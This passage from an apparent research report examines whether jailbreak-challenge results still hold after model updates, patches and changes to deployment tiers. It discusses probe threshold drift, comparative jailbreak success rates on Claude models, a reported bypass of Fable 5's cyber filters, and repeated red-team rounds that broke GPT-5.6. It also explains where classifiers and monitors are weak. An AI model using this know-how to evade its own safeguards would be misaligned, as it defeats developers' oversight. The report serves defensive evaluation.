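Safety training seems to disturb a probe more than ordinary training does. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B on a general instruction dataset and on two safety datasets. The threshold error was five to seven times larger after safety training than after general training. One safety dataset overlapped with the test prompts, but the other did not and gave a similar result. Shire and Kim think safety training may push harmless prompts towards the probe's harmful side, but they have not shown that this is the cause. The experiment used one model and a single training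 run per dataset, so it needs repeating. If the result holds, an update meant to make the model refuse more could disturb its probe more than a routine update would.

### Predicting and repairing the drift

The formula from the worked example describes these results fairly well. Shire and Kim rescaled the old harmless scores to the new mean and spread and counted how many passed T. This estimated the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 second-phase cells, a larger set that includes other layers of the models. Shifting only the mean was that accurate in 46 cells. Adjusting both mean and spread was less reliable in the cells that mattered most, the 22 where the rate had clearly changed, and came within a factor of 1.5 in 17 of them.

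A developer can therefore check a probe after an update without any new labelled data, by running the stored harmless prompts through the new model and using the mean and spread of their scores to calculate the expected false-positive rate at T. Across the layers tested in the first phase, this check caught about 92% of the cells in which the rate had doubled or halved, while a rule based on AUROC caught 2%. The check also cleared about 90% of the other cells.

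The repair is also simple. The developer sets a new T from the new scores of the same harmless prompts. In all nine first-phase cells, this brought the false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Detection does not necessarily recover. For the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection was about 40% before the update and 35% after the repair, so a challenge before the update would have tested a slightly stronger probe than the repaired one. The developer also has to protect the stored prompts from tampering. When Shire and Kim contaminated 1% of them, the repaired probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

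An earlier study, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), found a different kind of damage. It tested frozen probes on two open models under twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run, did little harm, with AUROC falling by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. After fine-tuning, it fell that far in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Probes for private information degraded most and probes for refusals least. New probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the activations, but in a different direction from the one the old probe measured.

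None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells would count as stale by Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim can't explain the difference, since the two studies used different models, data and training. One possible reason is that Duan pooled results from six layers, while Shire and Kim's main results come from the layer where the probe worked best. They saw larger drops in other layers.

Duan also proposed a repair that maps the new activations back onto the old ones, and judged by AUROC, it worked in all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim tried two versions of such a mapping. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all nine first-phase cells with one version and in six of them with the other. A developer can therefore repair the ranking, which AUROC measures, and still have the wrong threshold.

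None of this shows that a deployed product has failed in this way. Shire and Kim studied open models with at most nine billion parameters, probably far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Their main results concern a single linear probe used alone, although a small neural network in its place failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cells. They also decided how to classify the 18 cells after seeing the scores. Most importantly, they explicitly assume that a developer replaces the model but leaves the probe and threshold unchanged, and they make no claim about any specific deployed system.

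### Refusals in three Claude models

Refusals have no separate threshold that a developer could re-set. The only way to find out whether a new model refuses as reliably as the old one is to attack both. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran this comparison on three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Claude Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin, and the study is independent of Anthropic.

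The test used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from fraud to cybersecurity to child safety. Another language model generated the attacks without a human expert. Two kinds of attack ran on every request against all three models, for a total of 15,652 attempts per model. One kind could take several steps for each request, while the other had a single try. When an automatic scorer marked an attempt as successful, five judge models from five companies evaluated the answer, and the attempt counted only if at least four of them classified it as harmful.

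| Share of attempts that succeeded | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of attack | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Several steps | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Single try | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Several steps, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Single try, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst. The attack success rate halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. If these figures are right, anyone who measured Fable 5 in June and assumed that a point release would behave about the same would have been badly wrong.

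The change varied by category. On cybersecurity requests, attacks succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1, so the newest model was much more resistant than the oldest. Fable 5.1 was also marginally the best of the three on child safety. It was the weakest of the three models in seven of the ten categories, and its highest attack success rate was 13.52%, for criminal and economic harm. None of the categories is specifically about biological or chemical weapons, so the study provides little evidence about the topics that Anthropic's challenges covered.

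Part of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. In the multi-step attacks, the three models were much closer among attempts that got a reply, and Franco concludes that Fable 5's lead there came largely from how often it declined to engage. The lead is still real, since an attacker who gets no answer gains nothing. In the single-try attacks, the large differences remained even among answered attempts.

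Franco counts an empty reply as a refusal. But models usually refuse in words, and Franco reached all three models through a commercial gateway, so a filter outside the model could have produced some of the empty replies. In that case, the figures describe both the model and an unknown part of its safeguards. Franco says the study does not model the full set of safeguards in a real product, which would lower the success rates.

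A more serious weakness in the comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 is that Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacking model, so part of the increase may come from a better attacker. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised the success rates of single-try and multi-step attacks about equally, whereas the single-try rate rose far more. This is not very convincing, because skill at writing a first attempt would matter most when the attacker gets only one. Franco also writes that there was no gap between the two Fable models among answered multi-step attempts, although the study's own figures are 9.74% and 12.07%. A better argument is that success on child-safety requests in the multi-step attacks fell by almost half, which a stronger attacker would not cause. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show whether the attacker contributed to the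 increase, but Franco has not done this and claims confidence only in the direction of the change.

Even the direction of the change in robustness depends partly on the judging. Fable 5 was the most robust model at every level of agreement among the judges. But if one or two votes out of five were enough to count an attack as successful, the least robust model would be Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.1. The most reliable comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, because they faced the same attacker. Robustness improved between those two, so a result for the older model would have understated the newer model's robustness.

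OpenAI measured a small drop in policy compliance from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 on difficult cyber conversations. Together with Franco's results, this is a good reason not to assume that refusals carry over from one version to the next.

### Whether developers refit their classifiers

The obvious reply to Shire and Kim is that no competent developer would leave an old probe on a new model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence for this. Anthropic's researchers did their earlier analysis with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in the final design reads Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it guards.

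Google DeepMind takes a similar approach. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect cyber misuse from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they meant to monitor, and chose thresholds on separate validation data. They say their findings informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives the clearest description of a routine for every release. The method, from Cisco AI Defense, is for detectors that are retrained often. After each retraining, the developer scores harmless examples with the new detector and converts its raw scores to a fixed scale, on which a threshold of 0.5 always corresponds to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A customer who blocks at 0.5 can then keep that setting through every update.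 Berlin tested the method only on credit-card fraud, where the actual false-positive rate was within 2.3% of its target at rates from 10% down to 0.1% (for example, a 1% target gave 1.02%). The method is for retrained detectors, but the same recalibration works when the model is retrained and the detector stays the same.

A developer cannot reuse an old probe on a new model whose activation lists have a different length, which is why Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3. The risk that a developer forgets to refit a probe is therefore greatest for updates that keep the model's structure, such as extra training under the same product name. Outsiders are also less likely to hear about these updates. Anthropic and Google fitted probes to particular models, which is evidence that they understand the problem but doesn't establish that they refit and recalibrate after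 every small update.

If they do, the reply answers Shire and Kim's specific worry but not the broader one about challenge results. A developer who refits the probe has replaced part of the tested configuration with something the challenge participants never attacked. Recalibration is only meant to produce the right number of false positives. Berlin points out that a detector that had stopped catching anything could still meet that target, and therefore compares detection rates separately before a release. A good detection rate on stored attacks also doesn't show how well the new probe would withstand people who adapt to it, and Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements did not significantly reduce the success of such adaptive attacks.

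## When safeguards are patched or loosened after launch

Premise 3 is that no change since the test has weakened a model's safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is a good case for examining this premise because Anthropic tightened one of the model's filters three weeks after release and loosened another about five weeks later. By August, Anthropic had partly replaced the filters covered by the pre-launch tests.

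### Testing before the launch

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners. Anthropic added new filters to Fable 5 so that it could offer the model to everyone. The cybersecurity filters follow the probe-and-classifier design from January. When they flag a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) usually answers it.

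In its launch post, Anthropic wrote that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Nearly all of those hours went into attacking a different model, Opus 4.8, behind the same classifier and a similar probe. According to the system card, the bounty, which Anthropic ran with the security company Gray Swan, had a public and a private part. The public part, on Opus 4.8, had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June, which Anthropic converts into roughly 1,000 hours. Participants found two jailbreaks, each of which worked on a single task. The private part, on Fable 5 itself, had received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Unlike paying customers, participants couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, and they couldn't automate their attacks much because they had no access to the programming interface.

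Professional testers at the UK's AI Security Institute got further against the launch version of the cyber safeguards, according to findings Anthropic quotes in the card. Within a few hours they had a jailbreak that worked for single questions on topics such as exploiting software vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a long one. The institute called these interim results from a short test and warned against using the time its jailbreaks took to compare Fable 5 with other models.

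Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, had developed an attack that bypassed an earlier version of the safeguards and got Opus 4.8 to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. This is one of the few published figures for how long an update delays an attacker who already has a working method.

Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but it did not claim they were unbreakable. It promised to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak became public, so its case for releasing the model depended partly on patches it had not yet written.

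### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the filters seem to have changed within days. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after the launch, but got a normal answer by the time the article appeared. A user can't tell whether Anthropic adjusted the filters or a classifier just gave a borderline request different verdicts on different days.

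Claims of jailbreaks also came quickly. Kovacs, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined one researcher's examples and rejected them, because some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information already public.

Researchers at Amazon reported that they had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it applied export controls to both models on 12 June, which barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone.

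The company then trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic doesn't say how many more. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

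CyberScoop gives the block rate as "99.9%". The discrepancy matters if attackers can retry. If attempts were independent, 100 tries would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once at a block rate of exactly 99%, and about a 10% chance at 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and someone who set off the classifier 99 times might lose the account before succeeding. Still, a per-attempt block rate can make a safeguard look better than it is against a persistent user.

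The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Department of Commerce that tests AI systems, examined the safeguards from before and after the patch. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* presents this as a verdict on the new safeguards alone, which makes it sound like evidence that the patch worked. But if CAISI thought equally well of both versions, we can't tell from its verdict how much the patch improved them. The endorsement is still some evidence that the safeguards are strong, since CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had reported how many hours the testers spent and what they managed to get.

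### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic maintains that Amazon's technique exposed nothing dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Fortune (2026) quotes a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research and said it wasn't geared toward offensive purposes.

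The Trump administration described it very differently. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports the claim that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If so, the bypass was close to a universal jailbreak, and it appeared within three days of a launch that Anthropic had supported with a clean bounty result. If Anthropic is right, the bounty result and the bypass are compatible, because a bounty for universal jailbreaks provides little evidence about narrow ones. Anthropic's account is more detailed and, with so many models named, easier to check, but the company also had a stake in the dispute because its product was off the market.

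Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of any agreed way to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting one based on four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
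- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

In a later, fuller draft, Anthropic combines the four scores into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the calculated level but not lower it. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores, so Amazon's technique would presumably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's account and near the top on the administration's. The scale would therefore have made clear that the dispute was about what the technique could do, but it wouldn't have settled it.

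A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before other tools could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but it means that a run of low ratings can reflect better tools elsewhere rather than stronger safeguards.

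The discoverability criterion can give a score of zero to a jailbreak that is easy to find. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find, but it can also score zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. If a tester found a jailbreak in six hours and told only the developer, someone else could probably find it in a similar time. Those six hours are the important part for judging a challenge result, and the score could leave them out.

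### The safety margin and the biology update

Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests it believes are probably harmless, and calls this range the safety margin. Its draft sorts requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits; low-risk dual uses, such as finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find; and benign uses, such as debugging. Dual uses can help both attackers and defenders. The classifiers are supposed to block the first two groups, and the margin covers much of the third and some of the fourth. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the jailbreaks reported by 30 June fell within it.

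The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). A plainly harmful request scores 90, and a jailbreak disguises it well enough to lower its score by 35 points, to 55. If the classifier blocks everything from 40 upwards, it still blocks the disguised request. If the developer raises the threshold to 60 to block fewer legitimate requests, the same jailbreak works, even though the model hasn't changed.

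Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. At launch, Fable 5 had passed almost all biology questions to the weaker model, because Anthropic wanted to release it quickly and had not finished a more precise filter. Anthropic had said from the beginning that it hoped to relax this. It rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. After the change, Fable 5 could answer questions about lab results or symptoms, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

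*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes the same update as a loosening. Both descriptions can be true. In the example above, a retrained classifier that recognises harmful biology better might score the disguised request at 70 instead of 55, so the higher threshold would still catch it. Anthropic claims that the new boundary allows more and that the classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. These two changes affect robustness in opposite directions.

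The 85% figure can't show which effect was larger, because harmful requests are such a small part of the traffic. Imagine 100,000 fallbacks before the update, ten of them caused by people with dangerous aims. After an 85% cut, 15,000 remain. That total would be the same, to any sensible rounding, whether the new classifier caught all ten dangerous requests or none. To find out, someone has to measure detection on harmful requests, preferably with people trying to disguise them. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. It gives no rate, and no result from a new bounty or red-team exercise. The hours of cyber testing before the launch can't fill the gap, since they concerned other classifiers. (Nor can Franco's finding that Fable 5.1 was easier to jailbreak, since that model had also been retrained.)

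OpenAI gave more detail about a similar trade-off in the refusal training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of the model that followed GPT-5.5. It reports that the share of benign biology requests the model did not refuse rose from 91.7% to 98.9%, while the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, which it calls a slight safety regression. These figures come from testing the model without its monitors on fixed sets of prompts, but they show that the change reduced safety and roughly by how much.

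The August update may have done little harm. The launch filter blocked so much that most of what it caught was of no use to anyone building a weapon. Fable 5 also launched with the narrower weapons classifiers that Anthropic puts on all its recent leading models, and if these are still in place, the worst requests face a second check. But Anthropic said it set the wide margin because sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Those actors are the most likely to benefit from a narrower margin, and complaints from blocked students would not reveal whether they had.

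### What a patch shows

Anthropic's new cyber classifier instead tightened the safeguards. A patch that blocks a reported jailbreak 99% of the time clearly makes that jailbreak less useful, but it doesn't necessarily make the system more robust. Robustness in this report means the hours an expert needs to find a way in, and that depends on the flaws that remain.

Suppose a set of safeguards has ten flaws, each equally easy to find, and an attacker takes six hours on average to find the first. If the attacker finds each flaw independently and at a constant rate, any particular flaw would take 60 hours on average to find, since 60 / 10 = 6. After the developer fixes the first, nine are left, and the expected time to find the next is 60 / 9, or about 6.7 hours, so the patch adds 40 minutes. If there had been only one flaw, which also took six hours on average to find, fixing it would have left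 the attacker with nothing to find.

Flaws are rarely equal, so a patch is usually more valuable than in the first case. The table also includes a system with one easy flaw and nine hard ones.

| What the safeguards contain | Expected hours to the first jailbreak | Expected hours after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Ten flaws, 60 hours each | 6 | 6.7 |
| One flaw of 7.5 hours, nine of 270 hours | 6 | 30, if the attacker found the easy one |
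| A single flaw | 6 | Nothing left to find |

(In the middle case, there is a one-in-five chance that the attacker comes across a hard flaw first, and then fixing it raises the expected time only to 6.1 hours.)

In every row, a tester broke the system in six hours and the patch now blocks the attack completely, so an outsider who knows only these two facts can't tell the three systems apart. They would need to know how long the next search takes on the patched system. Interpreting that time takes some care, because an attacker who has already broken a system knows more about it than a newcomer, as Trajectory Labs did when it adapted its attack.

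A good patch can close several flaws at once. A classifier retrained on many variations of an attack may learn to recognise the whole family. If the patch closed five of the ten equal flaws, the expected time would double to 12 hours. Retraining may also just make the classifier flag more requests of all kinds. The rise in false positives on coding and debugging suggests that Anthropic's patch widened the safety margin for cybersecurity to some extent. That would help against other jailbreaks too, at least until Anthropic reduces the false positives again, as it plans to.

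### Repeated rounds on GPT-5.6

The tests of GPT-5.6 come closer to measuring what remains after a patch, because the AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses found, and the institute attacked again. OpenAI reports in the system card that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round up to the launch, often within hours. Some worked on long tasks that the model carries out by itself, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix those jailbreaks, but the institute expects further testing to reveal similar ones.

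This pattern rules out the bottom row of the table, unless the fixes were so narrow that a small variation on the same attack got past them. In that case, the block rate on the original attack would be even less informative. The card doesn't give the number of rounds or the hours each one took, which would show whether attacks were getting harder to find. An increase from six hours to 30 would mean the patches had made the search much harder, while an increase from six to seven would mean they had made little difference.

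The institute broke every version it attacked, and OpenAI then made its last fixes, so the launch version had never survived a round of attacks. Those fixes may have been excellent, but the evidence for them is that they stop the attacks that prompted them.

OpenAI's other results have the same limitation. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used over 700,000 GPU hours, and the best attack it found succeeded on 10% of a set of cyber tasks. After further fixes, that attack succeeded on 0%. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, and OpenAI fixed all their findings before the launch. The same chapter includes the institute's expectation of more jailbreaks. Without it, a reader might take the 0% result and the fixed findings to mean that the system was close to unbreakable.

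Unlike a criminal, the institute could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought, knew the exact wording of the policy and saw in real time how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The hours it needed therefore underestimate how long an outside attacker would take. They are still useful for comparing one round with the next, provided the institute's access stayed the same. They can't be used to rank GPT-5.6 against Fable 5, because the institute had different amounts of time for each and was still adapting its methods to long tasks when it tested Fable 5.

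### Whether constant patching makes the product stronger

Developers can reply that this is unfair to patching, because real attackers face safeguards that keep changing. A jailbreak that wins a challenge works for as long as the organisers freeze the system, but in production it may stop working within days, and anyone who relied on it has to start again. Developers also see real attacks. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks, and its stated goal is to make them slow and costly enough to catch before anyone uses them at scale. On this view, the product should be stronger than any version that participants attacked, so a frozen test gives a lower bound on its strength.

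The best published evidence for this comes from Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen that sells a guardrail, its name for a classifier that screens requests and answers. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how the company has largely automated its updates since April 2026. An update begins when Sangfor's staff confirm that a new jailbreak technique or a new kind of harmful content is getting past the guardrail, and supply at least 30 examples. The system then works through three stages:

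1. Language models generate about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless but similar in style or subject.
2. Another stage removes faulty examples and keeps all those that the current guardrail gets wrong or is unsure about, along with some of the easier ones.
3. The system retrains the guardrail from its base model on the examples from all rounds so far. It releases the new version if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and has lost no more than five points on any earlier one.

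The score is F1, which combines the share of harmful examples the guardrail catches with the share of its blocks that are correct, and 100 is perfect. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, down from 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand. Between April and June, 15 new threats needed an update, and the system handled 14. The other was an attack in a language with little training data, which the system passed to staff after failing twice.

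These are the company's own figures, and several of the researchers work there. The speed is still impressive and suggests that the daily patches in Clymer and colleagues' example are realistic for a small classifier. The updates also did not damage what the guardrail already did well. Scores on threats from earlier rounds stayed above 94, and on six general safety tests the last version was at most a quarter of a point worse than the first. Ming and colleagues give separate figures for two threats, and false positives fell steeply on both, probably because half the new examples were harmless.

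Their results also let readers test whether patches for known threats help against unknown ones. They describe six of the threats in detail and report every guardrail version's score on each, including versions that Sangfor had not yet trained on that threat.

| Threat, in order of its update | Original guardrail | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First jailbreak technique | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
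| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Physically dangerous misinformation | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Second jailbreak technique | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Third jailbreak technique | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

Five updates for other threats raised the score on the third jailbreak technique by less than 11 points. The update for that technique then raised it by 28 points. Across the five threats whose own update came after others, the earlier updates added about seven points on average, while the threat's own update added about 36. This pattern looks much more like the top row of the flaw table than the bottom one.

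Each update also gave some protection against other attacks of the same type. For each of the three jailbreak techniques, the researchers tested the guardrail on a published attack of the same type that was not in its training data, and the scores rose to between 92 and 98 after the corresponding update. So a patch that "blocks the reported technique" can block more than the exact prompts in the report, and Anthropic's patch may have done so too.

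A patch can also make a guardrail worse at handling threats it hasn't been trained on. During the update for the second jailbreak technique, an extra stage of training raised the guardrail's score on every threat it had already been trained on, but lowered its score on the third technique, which was still new to it, from 73.2 to 68.7. This is a single case, and the next update fixed the drop. But nobody at Sangfor would have known about the drop at the time without examples of the third technique.

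These tests used fixed sets of examples, mostly taken from customers' traffic, and no one tried to beat the updated guardrail. They covered only single requests or single exchanges. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so Sangfor's results don't cover the kind of attack the institute used to break GPT-5.6.

Whether constant patching makes a product stronger also depends on the measure. It may barely change the time an attacker needs to find a jailbreak, but it limits how long each jailbreak lasts. If finding one takes F hours on average and the developer needs D hours to notice and fix it, a persistent attacker with an endless supply of flaws has a working jailbreak for this share of the time:

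share = D / (F + D)

With F at 6.7 hours and D at 24, the share is 78%. If F is 50 hours, the average for the people who beat Anthropic's demo in 2025, the share falls to 32%. On a system that never changes, the attacker keeps the first jailbreak forever, so patching helps in both cases. But it helps only modestly when jailbreaks are easy to find, unless the developer also patches very quickly.

The weak point is D, because it includes the time it takes to notice a threat. Sangfor's 16 to 24 hours start when staff confirm a threat, so they exclude however long it had been getting through before then. Bounty participants report their successes to get paid, while someone planning an attack has every reason to keep quiet. Sangfor automatically searches its traffic for new kinds of harmful content and alerts staff only once at least 30 similar conversations have accumulated. That threshold is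 reasonable for spotting a trend among customers, but a careful attacker who needs three answers a day, the figure Clymer and colleagues used, could work for more than a week before reaching it.

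## When the same model is deployed in different products and access tiers

Even if a developer changes nothing after a challenge, the result may not apply to a particular user, because developers offer the same model through several products and set up the safeguards differently in each. So Premise 4, that the product wraps the model the same way the challenge did, can be true for one customer and false for another at the same time.

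When the export controls ended, Anthropic restored Fable 5 on the Claude.ai chat app, the coding agent Claude Code, the agent Claude Cowork, and the Claude Platform, which includes the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses to call the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists access there as still returning. This suggests that access through cloud services can return on a separate schedule, but it doesn't show that their safeguards were weaker.

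### One model, several sets of safeguards

The largest differences are between access tiers. Members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend critical software, get Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. At launch, Anthropic also planned a tier for selected biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones. It called this tier Fable 5 in one part of its launch post and Mythos 5 in another. A challenge result for "Mythos 5" would therefore need a note on which safeguards were in place when participants attacked it.

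The public version also differs between products, though by less. Anthropic says in the system card that system prompts and classifier settings "vary by surface", meaning by the product through which people reach the model. When it tested Fable 5 on plainly harmful requests in seven languages, 98.51% of the replies on Claude.ai were harmless, compared with 96.94% through the API without a system prompt, so harmful replies were about twice as common through the API. Claude.ai also refused more harmless requests (0.49% compared with 0.01%).

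Much of this difference comes from the Claude.ai system prompt. Before launch, Anthropic found that the model had become worse at handling some conversations about suicide and gave overly specific advice on illegal drugs. It changed the prompt, which largely fixed the first problem and significantly reduced the second, and it plans to train both fixes into later models. Until then, a company that builds its own app on the API and writes its own prompt doesn't get them.

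OpenAI's cybersecurity tiers work similarly. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels and illustrates them with two requests. The first is for working code that demonstrates a published vulnerability. The default GPT-5.5 declines, or a monitor flags the chat, while GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access writes the code. The second request is to run the code against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access offers safer checks instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool and tries it on a local copy.

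The classifiers block users with Trusted Access less often, although OpenAI says the safeguards still stop credential theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5-Cyber differently, mainly to make it more permissive. Results from a challenge on the default GPT-5.5 therefore fail to apply to GPT-5.5-Cyber under both premise 2 and premise 4.

OpenAI could fairly argue that the hours these users would need to find a jailbreak hardly matter, because the users are vetted. Safety then depends on the vetting and on keeping others out of their accounts, and a jailbreak challenge measures neither. Someone who steals a verified account doesn't need a jailbreak for anything its tier already allows. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because since 1 June it has required individuals with access to its most permissive cyber models to turn on stronger account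 security.

### What a challenge leaves out

Deployed systems have features that a challenge may lack, some of which make them more robust and others less. In the table, a positive gap means the deployed system is more robust than the tested one.

| Feature of production | Effect on the gap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Account bans | Positive | Attackers lose time and must find new accounts |
| Delayed review | Positive for long campaigns | Reviewers can stop an attacker later, but can't take back an answer |
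| Rate limits and charges | Positive | Automated searches become slower and more expensive |
| Exemptions for verified users | Negative for those accounts | Some classifiers block less or are switched off |
| Tools, such as running code or reading files | Usually negative | Harmful material has more ways in, and a successful attack can do more |
| Long agent sessions | Either | An attacker can split up a task, but the classifiers have more chances to catch it |
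| Languages outside the tests | Probably negative | Classifiers have seen fewer examples |

How much each feature matters depends on the product. OpenAI says its thresholds for acting against accounts vary by product surface, so the benefit of bans differs among GPT-5.5 users. Charges can differ too. In the later bounties in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, participants accessed the guarded model through a special name that used no credits. A customer attacking Fable 5 through the API pays $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Those charges would deter a casual attacker more than a criminal group.

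The evidence on long sessions is mixed. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known browser flaws, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average. A tester who stopped after ten turns might have recorded many of those sessions as unblocked. The early turns probably achieved little, since Anthropic reports that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber evaluations, but nobody was trying to get past the safeguards in those evaluations.

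When people tried to jailbreak Fable 5, the AI Security Institute found that single answers were much easier to get than a complete long task. A challenge made up of single questions would have overstated how easy it was to misuse Fable 5 for a whole cyberattack at that point. This is not a general rule, because some of the institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 worked on long tasks.

Automated tests can also be shorter than real use. For one set of comparisons, *Constitutional Classifiers++* cut recorded attacks to at most 20,000 tokens, or roughly 15,000 English words. Anthropic says Fable 5 can stay focused over millions of tokens. Results from the first 20,000 tokens don't establish how well a classifier works much later in such a session.

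Anthropic's test covered seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, which is better than testing only in English. But the one threat that Sangfor's automated updates failed to counter was an attack in a language with little training data, so a user of such a language may well face a weaker classifier than the challenge participants did.

### Faulty connections around a sound classifier

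The developer chose all these differences, or at least knows about them. Other differences are mistakes, such as the infrastructure bugs that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports were found during development and red-teaming.

To see how such a bug can act as a jailbreak when the classifier itself is sound, it helps to follow one request through a typical product:

1. The product assembles the conversation, including the system prompt, any files and the output of any tools.
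2. It sends this text to the model and to the classifier.
3. The classifier scores the text.
4. The product compares the score with its threshold.
5. If the score is too high, the product stops the answer before the user sees it.

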